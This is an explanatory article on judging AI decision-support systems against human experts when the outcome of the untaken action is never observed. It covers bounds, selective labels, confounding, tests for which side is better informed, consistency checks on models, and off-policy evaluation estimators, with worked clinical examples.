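# Comparing AI decision support with human experts when the outcome of the action not taken is never seen

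## What is missing when only one action is taken

AI decision support is software that recommends an action to a person who has the authority to decide, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or a judge setting bail. To find out whether the software helps, researchers compare the expert alone, the expert with AI, and the AI alone. This comparison is difficult because when the expert chooses a different action from the one the software recommends, only the expert's action takes place, and nobody learns what the recommended action would have led to.

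*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical case. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather withhold them and monitor the patient closely, because the patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. Lung clots kill as many as 30% of untreated patients, but clots this small may not need treatment, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

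Suppose Dr. Parker withholds the drug and the patient is well three months later. The patient might have been just as well on the drug. If the patient had died, Dr. Parker could have argued that the drug would have caused a fatal bleed. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) notes that a decision maker can always defend a bad result this way, and that no observation can confirm or refute the defence.

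### Potential outcomes and policies

Action 0 is monitoring and action 1 is the blood thinner. The patient has two potential outcomes, Y(0) under monitoring and Y(1) under the drug. Each equals 1 if the patient dies or has a major bleed, and 0 otherwise. D is the action the expert takes, and A is the action the AI recommends. Here D = 0 and A = 1, so the hospital records Y(0), while Y(1) is the counterfactual outcome, the potential outcome of the action Dr. Parker did not take.

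The effect of the drug on this patient is Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with the drug minus the outcome without it, and only one of the two can be observed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways round it. One is to assume that things are stable, as someone does who flicks a switch, sees the light come on, and assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. This assumption is seldom as safe for patients. The other is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on one person, using the people who received each action to learn about that action. Holland stressed that both ways rest on assumptions that are usually untestable.

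Average outcomes are enough to compare policies, which are rules that assign an action to each case. Dr. Parker's habits are one policy, the AI's recommendations are another, and "treat nobody" would be a third. A policy's value is the average outcome if that policy decided every case. With bad outcomes coded as 1 and all others as 0, the value is the rate of bad outcomes, so lower is better. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) points out that a hospital able to put a policy into practice could try it on many patients and average the results. Hospitals mostly cannot do that with a treatment rule whose safety is in doubt.

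The notation also requires that one person's treatment not affect anyone else's outcome. The economist Charles Manski states this requirement in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), where he works through a similar choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment. The requirement is reasonable for blood clots but much less so for vaccines or scarce intensive-care beds.

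### A thousand patients

Take 1,000 patients for whom an expert made the decision and an AI's recommendation is also on file.

| | Patients | Bad outcomes under the expert's action | Bad outcomes under the AI's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and AI agree | 700 | 70 | 70 |
| Expert and AI disagree | 300 | 60 | unknown, 0 to 300 |
| All | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 70 to 370 (7% to 37%) |

Where the two agree, the AI's action is the expert's action, so the same 70 bad outcomes count for both. In the other 300 cases, nobody carried out the AI's recommendation. At best none of those patients would have had a bad outcome under it, and at worst all of them would. The expert's policy value is 13% and the AI's is between 7% and 37%, so the AI may be up to 6 points better than the expert or up to 24 points worse. The possible loss is larger because only 60 of the 300 patients had bad outcomes under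 the expert's action, while 240 had good ones.

Statisticians use the term bounds for a range like this, which contains every answer compatible with the data when the assumptions are too weak to give a single number. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a hospital study, gives the same procedure for any yes-or-no outcome. The lower bound counts only the bad outcomes observed among patients who received an action, and the upper bound adds everyone who did not receive it. According to Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried the idea in 1953 on surveys with missing answers and abandoned it because the results were so conservative. Manski brought it into causal inference in 1990.

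Ding warns that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero. Here, the bounds on the difference between the AI and the expert always include zero, because the AI's best case is always at least as good as the expert's record and its worst case is never better than that record. More data of the same kind would not narrow the AI's range, because its width is the share of cases in which the AI and the expert disagree. A million patients in the same proportions would again give 7% to 37%.

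The missing number is the rate of bad outcomes that the 300 disputed cases would have had under the AI's action. The AI's policy is better if that rate is below 20%, and the expert's is better if it is above 20%. The 10% rate from the 700 agreed cases may not apply to the disputed ones, though assuming it does would put the AI at 10% overall, 3 points ahead of the expert. The expert's rate was 20% in the disputed cases, twice the rate in the agreed ones. The expert could have chosen badly, or those patients could have been sicker and would have done badly under either action, and the table would be the same in both situations.

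Every method of comparing the two policies narrows the range by adding an assumption, an experiment or someone's judgement to the recorded data. Suppose the AI recommended the drug in all 300 disputed cases and the expert chose monitoring. An analyst who assumes that the drug never harms anyone can conclude that the 240 patients who did well would also have done well on the drug, which narrows the AI's range to between 7% and 13%. But this assumption decides which policy is better regardless of the outcomes, and it is false for blood thinners, which cause bleeding.

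### Why similar patients may not fill the gap

A more careful analyst would look for patients with the same recorded age, test results and history who received the action the AI recommends, and use their outcomes in place of the missing ones. Reweighting past decisions is a refined version of this method. How well either works depends on which patients the expert chose for that action.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this defect in data in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are selective when outcomes are recorded only for cases in which the decision maker chose a particular action. For example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a graduate student while consulting for a small-loans company.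 When the loan officers had approved an applicant the AI would have refused, the company could check the AI's prediction against the repayment record. It had no such record for applicants the officers had refused but the AI would have approved. Lending is the easier kind of case because a refused loan cannot default, so only the second kind of disagreement leaves an outcome unknown. With Dr. Parker's patient, either action can end badly, so disagreements in both directions leave an outcome unknown.

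The next difficulty is unmeasured confounding, which occurs when the expert saw something that affected both the choice of action and the outcome but is missing from the data. A nurse, Adam Hart, gave an example in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An AI alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, led a senior nurse to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Hart examined the woman, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, and refused to give them because he feared that her kidneys could not clear the fluid and that it would end up in her lungs. A physician instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Nobody saw what the fluids would have done. If the catheter were missing from the hospital's data, an analyst would match the woman with patients whose kidneys worked, find that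 fluids had helped them, and count that as evidence for the alert.

A record could at least show that a patient has a catheter. But clinicians also go by how patients answer questions and how they walk, Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at Berkeley, told the magazine. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes such knowledge as compounding the problem of selective labels, because the data then lack both the outcomes and the reasons they are missing. No statistical test can establish that the data contain every confounder, so Gottesman and colleagues ask clinicians to judge whether anything important is absent.

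Even complete records are no use for judging an action that nobody ever took. Each action must have been taken reasonably often in similar cases, a condition called overlap. When Gottesman and colleagues trained an algorithm on intensive-care records of sepsis, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. With almost no untreated patients to learn from, the algorithm rated the untried option above treatments with known bad results.

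### Three questions about the same advice

People discussing whether an AI "beats" the experts tend to conflate three questions: whether the AI's action is better than the expert's, whether showing the advice improves the expert's decisions, and in which cases the expert should follow it. The answers can conflict, as the example of the thousand patients shows.

Suppose we could see every counterfactual outcome. In 150 of the disputed cases, the AI recommended the drug and the expert chose monitoring; 30 of these patients did badly, but only 10 would have done so on the drug. In the other 150, the AI recommended monitoring and the expert gave the drug; 30 did badly, but 70 would have done so under monitoring. The AI alone would therefore have had 150 bad outcomes, or 15%, compared with the expert's 13%. Following the AI only when it recommended the drug would have lowered the rate to 11%.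 An expert who followed the AI only when it recommended monitoring would have had a rate of 17%, worse than either the expert or the AI alone.

Evaluating the AI alone therefore does not show what happens when an expert uses it. The effect of showing advice depends on which recommendations the expert accepts, and it cannot be observed in a single case, because the same doctor cannot decide that case afresh without the advice. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) separate these two questions and study the effect of showing advice by randomising whether a judge setting bail sees it. A third question is when to follow the AI and when to follow the expert. This concerns a new policy that combines their decisions, and an average over all patients can hide the answer.

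### Judging a prediction and judging an action

Developers often report how accurately a system predicts. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) use two decisions about rain in *Prediction Policy Problems* to explain why that accuracy is relevant to some decisions and not others. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because the umbrella does not affect the weather. A policymaker considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, and even the best forecast will not help with that. Prediction helps when the value of an action depends on what happens, but causal knowledge is needed when the action may change what happens.

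Their medical example is similar to the umbrella one. Replacing a hip or knee is painful and takes months to improve a patient's life, so it is futile for someone who will soon die of something else. Using data on 98,090 patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, they predicted who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. They also checked whether the patients at highest risk had the most to gain, using indirect measures of benefit: earlier physiotherapy, joint injections and visits for joint pain. They found no marked difference. Even in this example, the prediction needed some causal reasoning before it could support a decision.

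Dr. Parker's choice is closer to the rain dance, because the drug is meant to change whether the patient dies. A model could predict deaths from lung clots nearly perfectly under usual care without showing whether the drug helps this patient. Its accuracy would also not show that doctors make better decisions when they see its score, since they may already know the risk or ignore the score. Nor would it identify the patients for whom the advice is worth following, because a patient at high risk of death may benefit greatly from treatment or not at all. Pozzi and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, where they call accuracy a suitable measure for diagnoses but less applicable to treatment recommendations.

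Agreement with experts is the other common measure. The more often two policies agree, the less their values can differ. At 70% agreement the AI's value is uncertain by 30 points, and at 95% it would be uncertain by 5. But the agreement rate doesn't show which policy is better when they differ. In *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists*, a study of antibiotics for urinary infections in Lima, physicians agreed with the AI's first choice only 50.9% of the time. Yet when outside specialists compared the conflicting choices without knowing their source, they preferred the AI's in 92.7% of disagreements. Their preference is an opinion about the treatments, not an observed outcome, but it shows that low agreement need not mean bad advice.

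Agreement can also be high because the AI's advice influenced the clinicians. The systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* covers 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians picked the AI's top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time. The clinicians could see the AI's output as they chose, and their choice was the only standard of comparison, so the review treats the figure as concordance rather than accuracy.

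### When the truth comes out anyway

The problem is mild when the truth becomes known regardless of the decision. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first on their own and then with an AI's suggestion. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments, and the researchers could mark all of these right or wrong. Clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 and were correct in 379 of them. They rejected it in 104 and were correct in 33. There is no range of 7% to 37% here, because the clinician's diagnosis does not change which disease the ear has. However, these results cover only diagnosis, and whether a patient does better on one treatment than another is again a question about two potential outcomes. Even the true diagnosis is known only for some patients when doctors order the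 confirming test only for those they already suspect of having the disease.

Forecasters are even easier to compare. If two of them give different chances of rain, both can be scored against the next day's weather. Babichenko cites earlier proofs that a test can identify the better informed of two competing forecasters, and notes that such tests typically also encourage them to report what they really believe. In Babichenko's main example, a government and its opposition may disagree about a hundred decisions in a row, but the public sees only how the government's choices turned out.

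## What decisions and advice alone can prove

Babichenko asks whether a long record of a government's decisions, their results and the opposition's advice can show which side is better informed. The government stands for any decision maker and the opposition for any adviser, so the question also applies to a doctor and a piece of software.

One side is "better informed" here if it knows everything the other knows, plus something more that improves its choices on average. The observer does not know which side is better informed. Babichenko counts outcomes as benefits, so higher values are better, unlike the rates of bad outcomes in the thousand-patient example.

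### When both sides are honest

Suppose each side chooses what it thinks best. Babichenko gives an example in which the observer cannot tell the two sides apart. A safe action always yields 2. A risky action yields 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, so it is the better choice when its chance of success is above one half. The table describes two possible worlds, and each row covers a third of the rounds.

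| Decision maker takes | Adviser recommends | Chance of success in world A | Chance of success in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% | 40% |
| Safe | Risky | 80% | 40% |
| Risky | Risky | 80% | 80% |

In world A the adviser is better informed. The decision maker gives all projects in the first two rows a 40% chance of success, and only the adviser can tell the hopeless ones from the good ones. In world B the decision maker is better informed. The adviser gives all projects in the last two rows a 60% chance of success and cannot tell the weak ones from the strong ones.

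Both worlds produce the same record. The two sides agree on the safe action in a third of rounds, disagree in a third, and agree on the risky action in a third, where it succeeds four times in five. The worlds differ in what the risky action would have done in the rounds when the decision maker took the safe one. In the disputed rounds of world A, its average payoff would have been 2.6, so following the adviser would have gained 0.6 per round. In those of world B, its average payoff would have been 1.8, so following the adviser would have lost 0.2. More rounds would not help an observer tell the worlds apart, because nobody ever takes the risky action in disputed rounds. The observer cannot tell them apart even knowing that one side has all of the other's information. The same lack of outcomes made the bounds for the thousand patients so wide.

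### When both sides compete to be selected

The answer changes if each side cares only about being selected as the better informed. Babichenko concentrates on scoring tests, which give each round a score and select a winner from the average. If the two sides choose simultaneously, the following score identifies the better informed one:

- s = u, if the decision maker and the adviser choose the same action
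- s = −u / (n − 1), if they choose different actions

In this formula, u is the benefit (always positive) from the action the decision maker took, and n is the number of possible actions. The decision maker wins if the long-run average is zero or higher, and the adviser wins if it is negative. So the decision maker tries to match the adviser, and the adviser tries to avoid a match. Dividing by n − 1 offsets the decision maker's difficulty in matching when there are many actions.

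Suppose there are two actions, and both sides know that action 1 pays 9 and action 2 pays 1. The scores are then:

| | Adviser recommends 1 | Adviser recommends 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision maker takes 1 | 9 | −9 |
| Decision maker takes 2 | −1 | 1 |

A decision maker who always took action 1 would lose 9 points a round to an adviser who always recommended action 2, so the decision maker has to be unpredictable. If they take action 1 with probability p, their average score is 10p − 1 when the adviser recommends action 1 and 1 − 10p when the adviser recommends action 2. Only p = 1/10 keeps both averages from falling below zero, so the decision maker takes the better action one time in ten.

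In general, the decision maker's only safe strategy is to take each action with a frequency inversely proportional to its expected benefit. That requires knowing the expected benefits, which is why the game reveals information. Suppose one action is worth 9 points and the other 1, but which is which changes at random every round and only the adviser knows. The decision maker can do no better than toss a coin, and the adviser can recommend the worse action every time. Half the time the decision maker takes the better action, fails to match the recommendation, and loses 9 points; the other half, they take the worse action, match, and gain 1. The decision maker loses an average of 4 points per round, so the adviser wins.

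A better informed decision maker, who knows everything the adviser knows and more, can prevent this by ignoring the extra information and choosing each action with the frequency that suits what they both know. This keeps the expected score at zero, and a tie counts as a win for the decision maker. For a limited number of rounds T, Babichenko lowers the winning threshold for the total score to −T^(3/4) to allow for bad luck. After 10,000 rounds the threshold is −1,000, while the adviser in the coin-tossing example would have driven the total to about −40,000.

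The test works only because neither side is honest. In that example, the adviser demonstrates superior knowledge by giving bad advice.

### What the test costs

The decisions are bad too. When action 1 yields 9 and action 2 yields 1, a decision maker who takes action 1 one time in ten averages 1.8 per round. Always taking action 1 would yield 9 per round, and choosing by coin toss would average 5.

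Babichenko proves that better scoring cannot remove this problem. With two actions, no scoring test that identifies the better informed side can guarantee more than half of the attainable benefit, and a coin toss guarantees that much. The proof uses a safe action and a risky one with a very large prize. For example, the safe action might yield 100 and the risky one either 1,000,000 or 1. If the chance of the prize is 1%, the risky action is worth about 10,000 on average, and the decision maker should take it. If the chance is zero, it is worth 1, and the decision maker should take the safe action. But under any test that identifies the better informed side, the decision maker can take the risky action only slightly less often when the chance is zero than when it is 1%. A decision maker who usually takes it when the chance is 1% will therefore take it about half the time or more when the chance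 is zero.

A test can avoid most of the loss by using the matching game in only some rounds. Babichenko suggests playing it in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 100 of the first 10,000 rounds, and rewarding good results in all the others. The drawback is a small chance of selecting the wrong side. In a hospital, even this version would require doctors to choose some patients' treatments to win the game.

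### When one side sees the other's choice

The matching score fails when one side sees the other's choice before making its own, because the side that moves second can win without knowing which action is better. Decision support software usually gives its recommendation before the doctor decides, so the doctor can match it every time. A political opposition usually responds to what the government has done, so it can recommend something else every time.

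No other score solves the problem in general. A score would work only if it changed sign exactly where one action becomes better than the other. That point depends on the likely results of both actions, but the score for a round can use only the result of the action taken.

There is an exception when one of the two actions is safe, with a known result c, and the adviser speaks first. The observer then needs to learn only about the risky action, whose result is u. A round scores zero if the decision maker takes the safe action. If the decision maker takes the risky action, the round scores u − c when the adviser recommended the safe action and c − u when the adviser recommended the risky one. The adviser wins ties. A better informed adviser can give honest advice and expect a score no higher than zero. If the decision maker is better informed, they can expose wrong advice by taking the risky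 action whenever the adviser is wrong. Sometimes they must take a risky action they know to be bad because the adviser recommended it.

The exception no longer holds if the decision maker goes first. The decision maker can take the safe action, and an adviser who knows that the risky one was better cannot prove it.

Lending nearly fits the exception, because the lender knows the outcome of a refusal and the loan officer may see the AI's recommendation before deciding. But to prove the AI wrong, officers would have to approve loans they expected to default. Dr. Parker's decision about blood thinners does not fit the exception, since both monitoring and treatment can end badly.

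### How well the model fits an AI adviser

An AI system designed to recommend the best treatment gains nothing from being selected over the doctor. If the doctor is also trying to do what is best, the honest case applies, and we cannot tell from the record which of them has better information. The company selling the software may well want it to be selected, but under the matching score that would give the company a reason to make the software recommend bad treatments.

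The assumption about information is harder to satisfy. Software may have learned from more patients than any doctor will meet, while the nurse Adam Hart knew about a dialysis catheter because he had examined the woman who had it. The theorems do not cover cases like this, where each side has information the other lacks. The theorems also assume that both sides draw the right conclusions from their information, but an AI could have more information than a doctor, use it badly and recommend worse treatments.

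Babichenko also describes a more practical approach, in which both sides forecast the result of the action actually taken and the side with the smaller squared error is selected. This brings the problem closer to the older one of testing forecasters. A single forecaster is hard to test. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys proofs that someone who knows how the test works, but nothing about the events, can make forecasts that pass it.

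Comparing two forecasters is easier than testing one. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that an informed rival reverses the impossibility result. The test in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) checks whether each forecaster's probabilities match the observed frequencies given what the others predicted, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass. *On Comparison Of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) derives an essentially unique test from two simple requirements. The test compares the probabilities that each forecaster gave to the events that happened. If one gave rain an 80% chance and the other 60%, and it rains, the comparison moves in favour of the first by a factor of 80/60. Their later paper, *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), proves that a fixed number of rounds is enough to identify the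 informed forecaster, to any desired precision, if the two sets of forecasts differ enough.

Forecasts would be easy to collect from an AI, and doctors could write theirs down, but the observer could check only the forecasts for treatments that patients received. If one side knew everything the other did, more accurate forecasts for those treatments would be enough to settle the comparison. Otherwise, the AI might be excellent at predicting what happens to patients under monitoring but poor at predicting how blood thinners would have affected them.

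### Proving an error without an outcome

Contradictory advice can reveal an error even when nobody observes a result. Suppose an AI recommends blood thinners for a patient with a history of bleeding but advises against them for an otherwise identical patient without that history. A history of bleeding is a reason against the drug, so at least one recommendation must be wrong.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this idea into a general method. The researcher finds cases whose correct answers must be related in a known way, gives the model each case separately, and looks for answers that break the relation. A single violation proves that the model made an error, but doesn't show which answer is wrong.

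Fluri and colleagues began with chess programs, which play so much better than any human that people cannot reliably judge their individual evaluations. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who is winning. They gave 200,000 such positions to Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, the program estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, but after that move its estimate was 0%.

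Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe a replication of similar tests on another program, Stockfish, which was much more consistent when it used more computation to search deeper. Their own experiment tested six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 pairs of rotated positions. Even the best model rated the two positions within three pawns' worth of each other in only 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often called legal positions illegal.

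The bail test is closer to decision support. Fluri and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3.5-turbo to decide bail for 1,560 suspects, and then for versions of the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. The researchers could identify these errors without knowing what any suspect would have done if released. The low rate does not show that the other decisions were right, since a model that denied bail to everyone would have made no such errors.

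In forecasting, the checks come from the laws of probability. The chances that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%, but in 2023 GPT-4's totals were off by more than 20 points for 10.9% of the pairs of forecasts. It did worse on Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A, with large violations in 58.8% of cases.

The best recent models are far more consistent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for a probability directly and then for the quantities needed to calculate it, in separate questions. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own calculations by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger discrepancies, some of which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Within every model, answers with larger discrepancies tended to have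 larger errors. Arithmetic explains part of this pattern, because two answers to the same question cannot both be close to the truth if they are far apart.

A model that does well on one check may do poorly on another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models wrongly gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone in at most 10% of English items, but they reversed the expected order on 28% to 33% of questions about dose and response.

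A violation is also only as convincing as the rule it breaks. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, tested three models that predict heart disease, using 61 patients. All three ranked patients well, but in 77% to 87% of cases they lowered the predicted risk when the researchers worsened a warning sign on the electrocardiogram. That looks like a real fault. Another rule required the prediction to stay the same when the researchers switched the patient's sex. Men and women differ in their risk of heart disease, so a model may be right to break that rule. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the rules. Extra context raises a similar difficulty, because new facts can be a good reason to change a recommendation. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) therefore distinguishes added context from rewordings that leave the decision unchanged.

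### Consistent and wrong

How closely a model's consistency tracks its accuracy depends on which kind of consistency is checked. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) treated a model's probabilities as betting odds and calculated how much a gambler could be certain to win from the contradictions. If a model gave both American parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, a gambler could profit whoever won. Models that were more consistent about conditional probabilities also forecast better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the simple check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the relationship arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

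A model can therefore become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove contradictions, accuracy did not reliably improve. They also note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that an untrained language model could remove every contradiction they measured from GPT-5.1's forecasts, but the squared error rose by 4%. A model they trained to use the reasoning behind each forecast reduced the error by 9.3% while removing 82% to 90% of the inconsistency. Without that reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%.

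The clearest evidence against relying on consistency comes from questions with known answers. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 many versions of finance questions, with the text reworded or translated or the options reordered. Inconsistent answers were much more likely to be wrong, but 60% of all wrong answers were highly consistent. In more than three quarters of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Asking a second model would have missed many of these errors. The two models shared 159 consistent errors, while independent mistakes would have produced about 45 shared errors of any kind. The problem is worse on hard tasks. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), AI agents behaved consistently in 61 cases involving such tasks, but their answers were scored wrong in 52 of them.

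Consistency checks are also weak evidence of whether the AI is better than the expert. Researchers can test a model on thousands of altered cases, but a doctor who sees the same patient twice will remember the first decision. And if the AI advises giving the drug to Dr. Parker's patient but not to the similar patient with no history of bleeding, its advice is inconsistent, but the mistake may be in the second case. Its advice to treat Dr. Parker's patient could still be right.

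## How past decisions are reweighted to judge another policy

Hospitals and courts have years of recorded outcomes, which consistency checks do not use. Experts do not all make the same choices, so for many kinds of case, some expert has already taken the action an AI recommends. Off-policy evaluation uses such cases to estimate the value of one policy from records of decisions made under another.

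### A worked example

This example uses a new group of 1,000 patients. Their records include how ill each patient was, whether the doctors gave a treatment, and whether the patient died.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, untreated | 450 | 18 | 4% |
| Mild, treated | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Severe, untreated | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Severe, treated | 320 | 96 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 16% |

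Suppose an AI advises treating nobody. The doctors left 530 patients untreated, as the AI would have done, and 58 (10.9%) of them died. The death rate among all 1,000 patients was 16.0%, so the AI looks better than the doctors.

The comparison is unfair because the doctors treated most of the severe cases. Mild cases make up 60% of all patients but 85% of the untreated ones. Reweighting restores the original mix in three steps:

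1. Estimate how often the doctors took each action in each kind of case. They left 75% of mild patients and 20% of severe patients untreated.
2. Keep only the cases in which the doctors did what the AI advises. Here these are the 530 untreated patients.
3. Weight each of these cases by the inverse of its probability from step 1. A mild patient counts as 1/0.75, or 1.33 patients, and a severe one as 1/0.2, or 5.

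The 450 untreated mild patients now stand for all 600 mild patients, and the 80 untreated severe patients stand for all 400 severe ones. The weighted deaths come to 24 among mild patients and 200 among severe ones. The death rate under the AI's policy is 22.4%, which is 6.4 percentage points higher than under the doctors' policy.

The doctors treated 320 severe patients, of whom 96 died. How many would have died untreated was never observed. Half of the severe patients who went untreated died, so reweighting relies on the assumption that half of the treated ones, or 160, would also have died without treatment.

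### The main estimators

Let X be what the records show about a case, D the action the expert took, and Y the outcome. The expert takes action D in a case like X with estimated probability b(D | X), and the policy under evaluation would take it with probability π(D | X). For an AI that gives one firm recommendation, π is 1 for that action and 0 for every other. Each case has the weight w = π(D | X) / b(D | X). Finally, q(X, d) is a model's prediction of the outcome if a case like X received action d, and q(X, π) is its prediction for the action the evaluated policy would choose. With n cases, the estimators are:

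- Importance sampling: (1/n) Σ w·Y
- Weighted importance sampling: Σ w·Y / Σ w
- Outcome modelling: (1/n) Σ q(X, π)
- Doubly robust estimation: (1/n) Σ [q(X, π) + w·(Y − q(X, D))]

All four estimators give 22.4% for the thousand patients, but they are prone to different errors. An estimator is biased if its average over many repeated samples differs from the true value, and it has high variance if its estimate changes a lot from one sample to the next.

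Importance sampling is unbiased when the expert's probabilities are right, but according to *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), extreme weights tend to make its variance large. Suppose the doctors leave 25% of severe patients untreated in the long run, but by chance these records contain only 80 untreated severe patients instead of 100. With the true probability, each of the 80 has a weight of 4, and importance sampling gives a death rate of 18.4%. The weights add up to 920 instead of 1,000, so weighted importance sampling divides by 920 and gives 20.0%, which is closer to the true rate. The division introduces some bias in small samples, but according to *Balanced off-policy evaluation in general action spaces* (2019), it lowers the variance, and the estimate still converges on the right answer as records accumulate.

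Using the observed frequency of 20% gives a better estimate here than using the true probability of 25%, because it corrects for the shortage of untreated severe patients in this sample. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) studied a related effect in sequential decisions, where estimates can improve if analysts model the expert's choices using more of the case's history than the expert used. They proved that the longer history reduces variance in large samples but increases bias in small ones.

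Outcome modelling predicts outcomes directly, without weights. In the example, the model predicts that 4% of mild patients and 50% of severe patients would die untreated, and averaging those predictions over all 1,000 patients gives 22.4%. The variance is usually low because the model can draw on other cases when a kind of case has few records. But if the model has the wrong form, more data will not correct the error. For example, a model that ignored severity would predict 10.9% for everyone.

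The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and adds the weighted average of the model's errors. The model that ignores severity predicts 109 deaths among the weighted untreated patients, but there were 224, so the correction adds 11.5 points and restores the answer of 22.4%. If the weights ignore severity but the model includes it, the model's errors average zero in each group, and the answer is again 22.4%. The estimate is therefore correct if either the weights or the model is right. If both leave out severity, as they must when it is missing from the records, the estimate is 10.9%, so double robustness does not protect against unmeasured confounding.

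### When there are many decisions in a row

A doctor in intensive care may adjust a treatment every few hours. The weight of a patient's record is then the product of the ratios at every step:

w = π(D₁ | X₁)/b(D₁ | X₁) × π(D₂ | X₂)/b(D₂ | X₂) × … × π(D_T | X_T)/b(D_T | X_T)

If the AI recommends a single action at each step, one disagreement by the doctors makes the whole product zero, so the record gets no weight. Suppose the doctors take the recommended action 75% of the time at each step. After 13 steps, 0.75¹³ or 2.4% of records still match, which is about 24 of 1,000. Importance sampling counts each of these as 42 patients. If 30 of the 1,000 records happened to match and all 30 patients died, it would estimate a death rate of 126%. Weighted importance sampling cannot exceed 100%, but its estimate would still be based on 30 patients.

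These patients are also unlikely to be typical. A patient who leaves after three steps gives the doctors fewer chances to depart from the AI's advice than one who stays for 13, so short stays are over-represented among the matched patients. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that past records are most reliable for judging refinements of existing practice, because a policy close to the doctors' own matches more of their decisions.

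Per-decision importance sampling recovers some of the lost data when results arrive along the way. If R_t is the result recorded at step t and w_t is the product of the ratios up to that step only, the estimator is:

(1/n) Σ over cases Σ over steps w_t·R_t

A decision on the fifth day cannot affect a result on the second, so the per-decision estimator leaves out the later ratios. If the two policies agree on 75% of decisions at each step, 56% of records can contribute to the estimate of a result at the second step. Gottesman and colleagues give diabetes as a suitable case, since blood glucose readings show at every step whether the patient is in range. When the only outcome is death or survival at the end, the per-decision estimator is identical to the ordinary one. The per-decision estimator can also be weighted, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, warns that even then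 the variance is often too high to be practical.

Fitted Q evaluation extends outcome modelling to sequences. Here q(X_t, D_t) means the total result to expect if the patient receives action D_t now and the evaluated policy makes every later decision. The analyst begins at the last step and fits a model that predicts the result from the patient's condition and the action. At the step before, the model learns to predict this quantity:

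R_t + q(X_{t+1}, π)

The analyst fits a model to predict the result recorded at each step plus the predicted total from the patient's next recorded condition onwards, assuming the AI's policy is followed from there. The fitting starts at the last decision and works back to the first. This method uses every step of every record, including records in which the doctors disagreed with the AI. However, errors in one round of fitting carry over into the next, and the model has to extrapolate where doctors seldom took the AI's preferred action.

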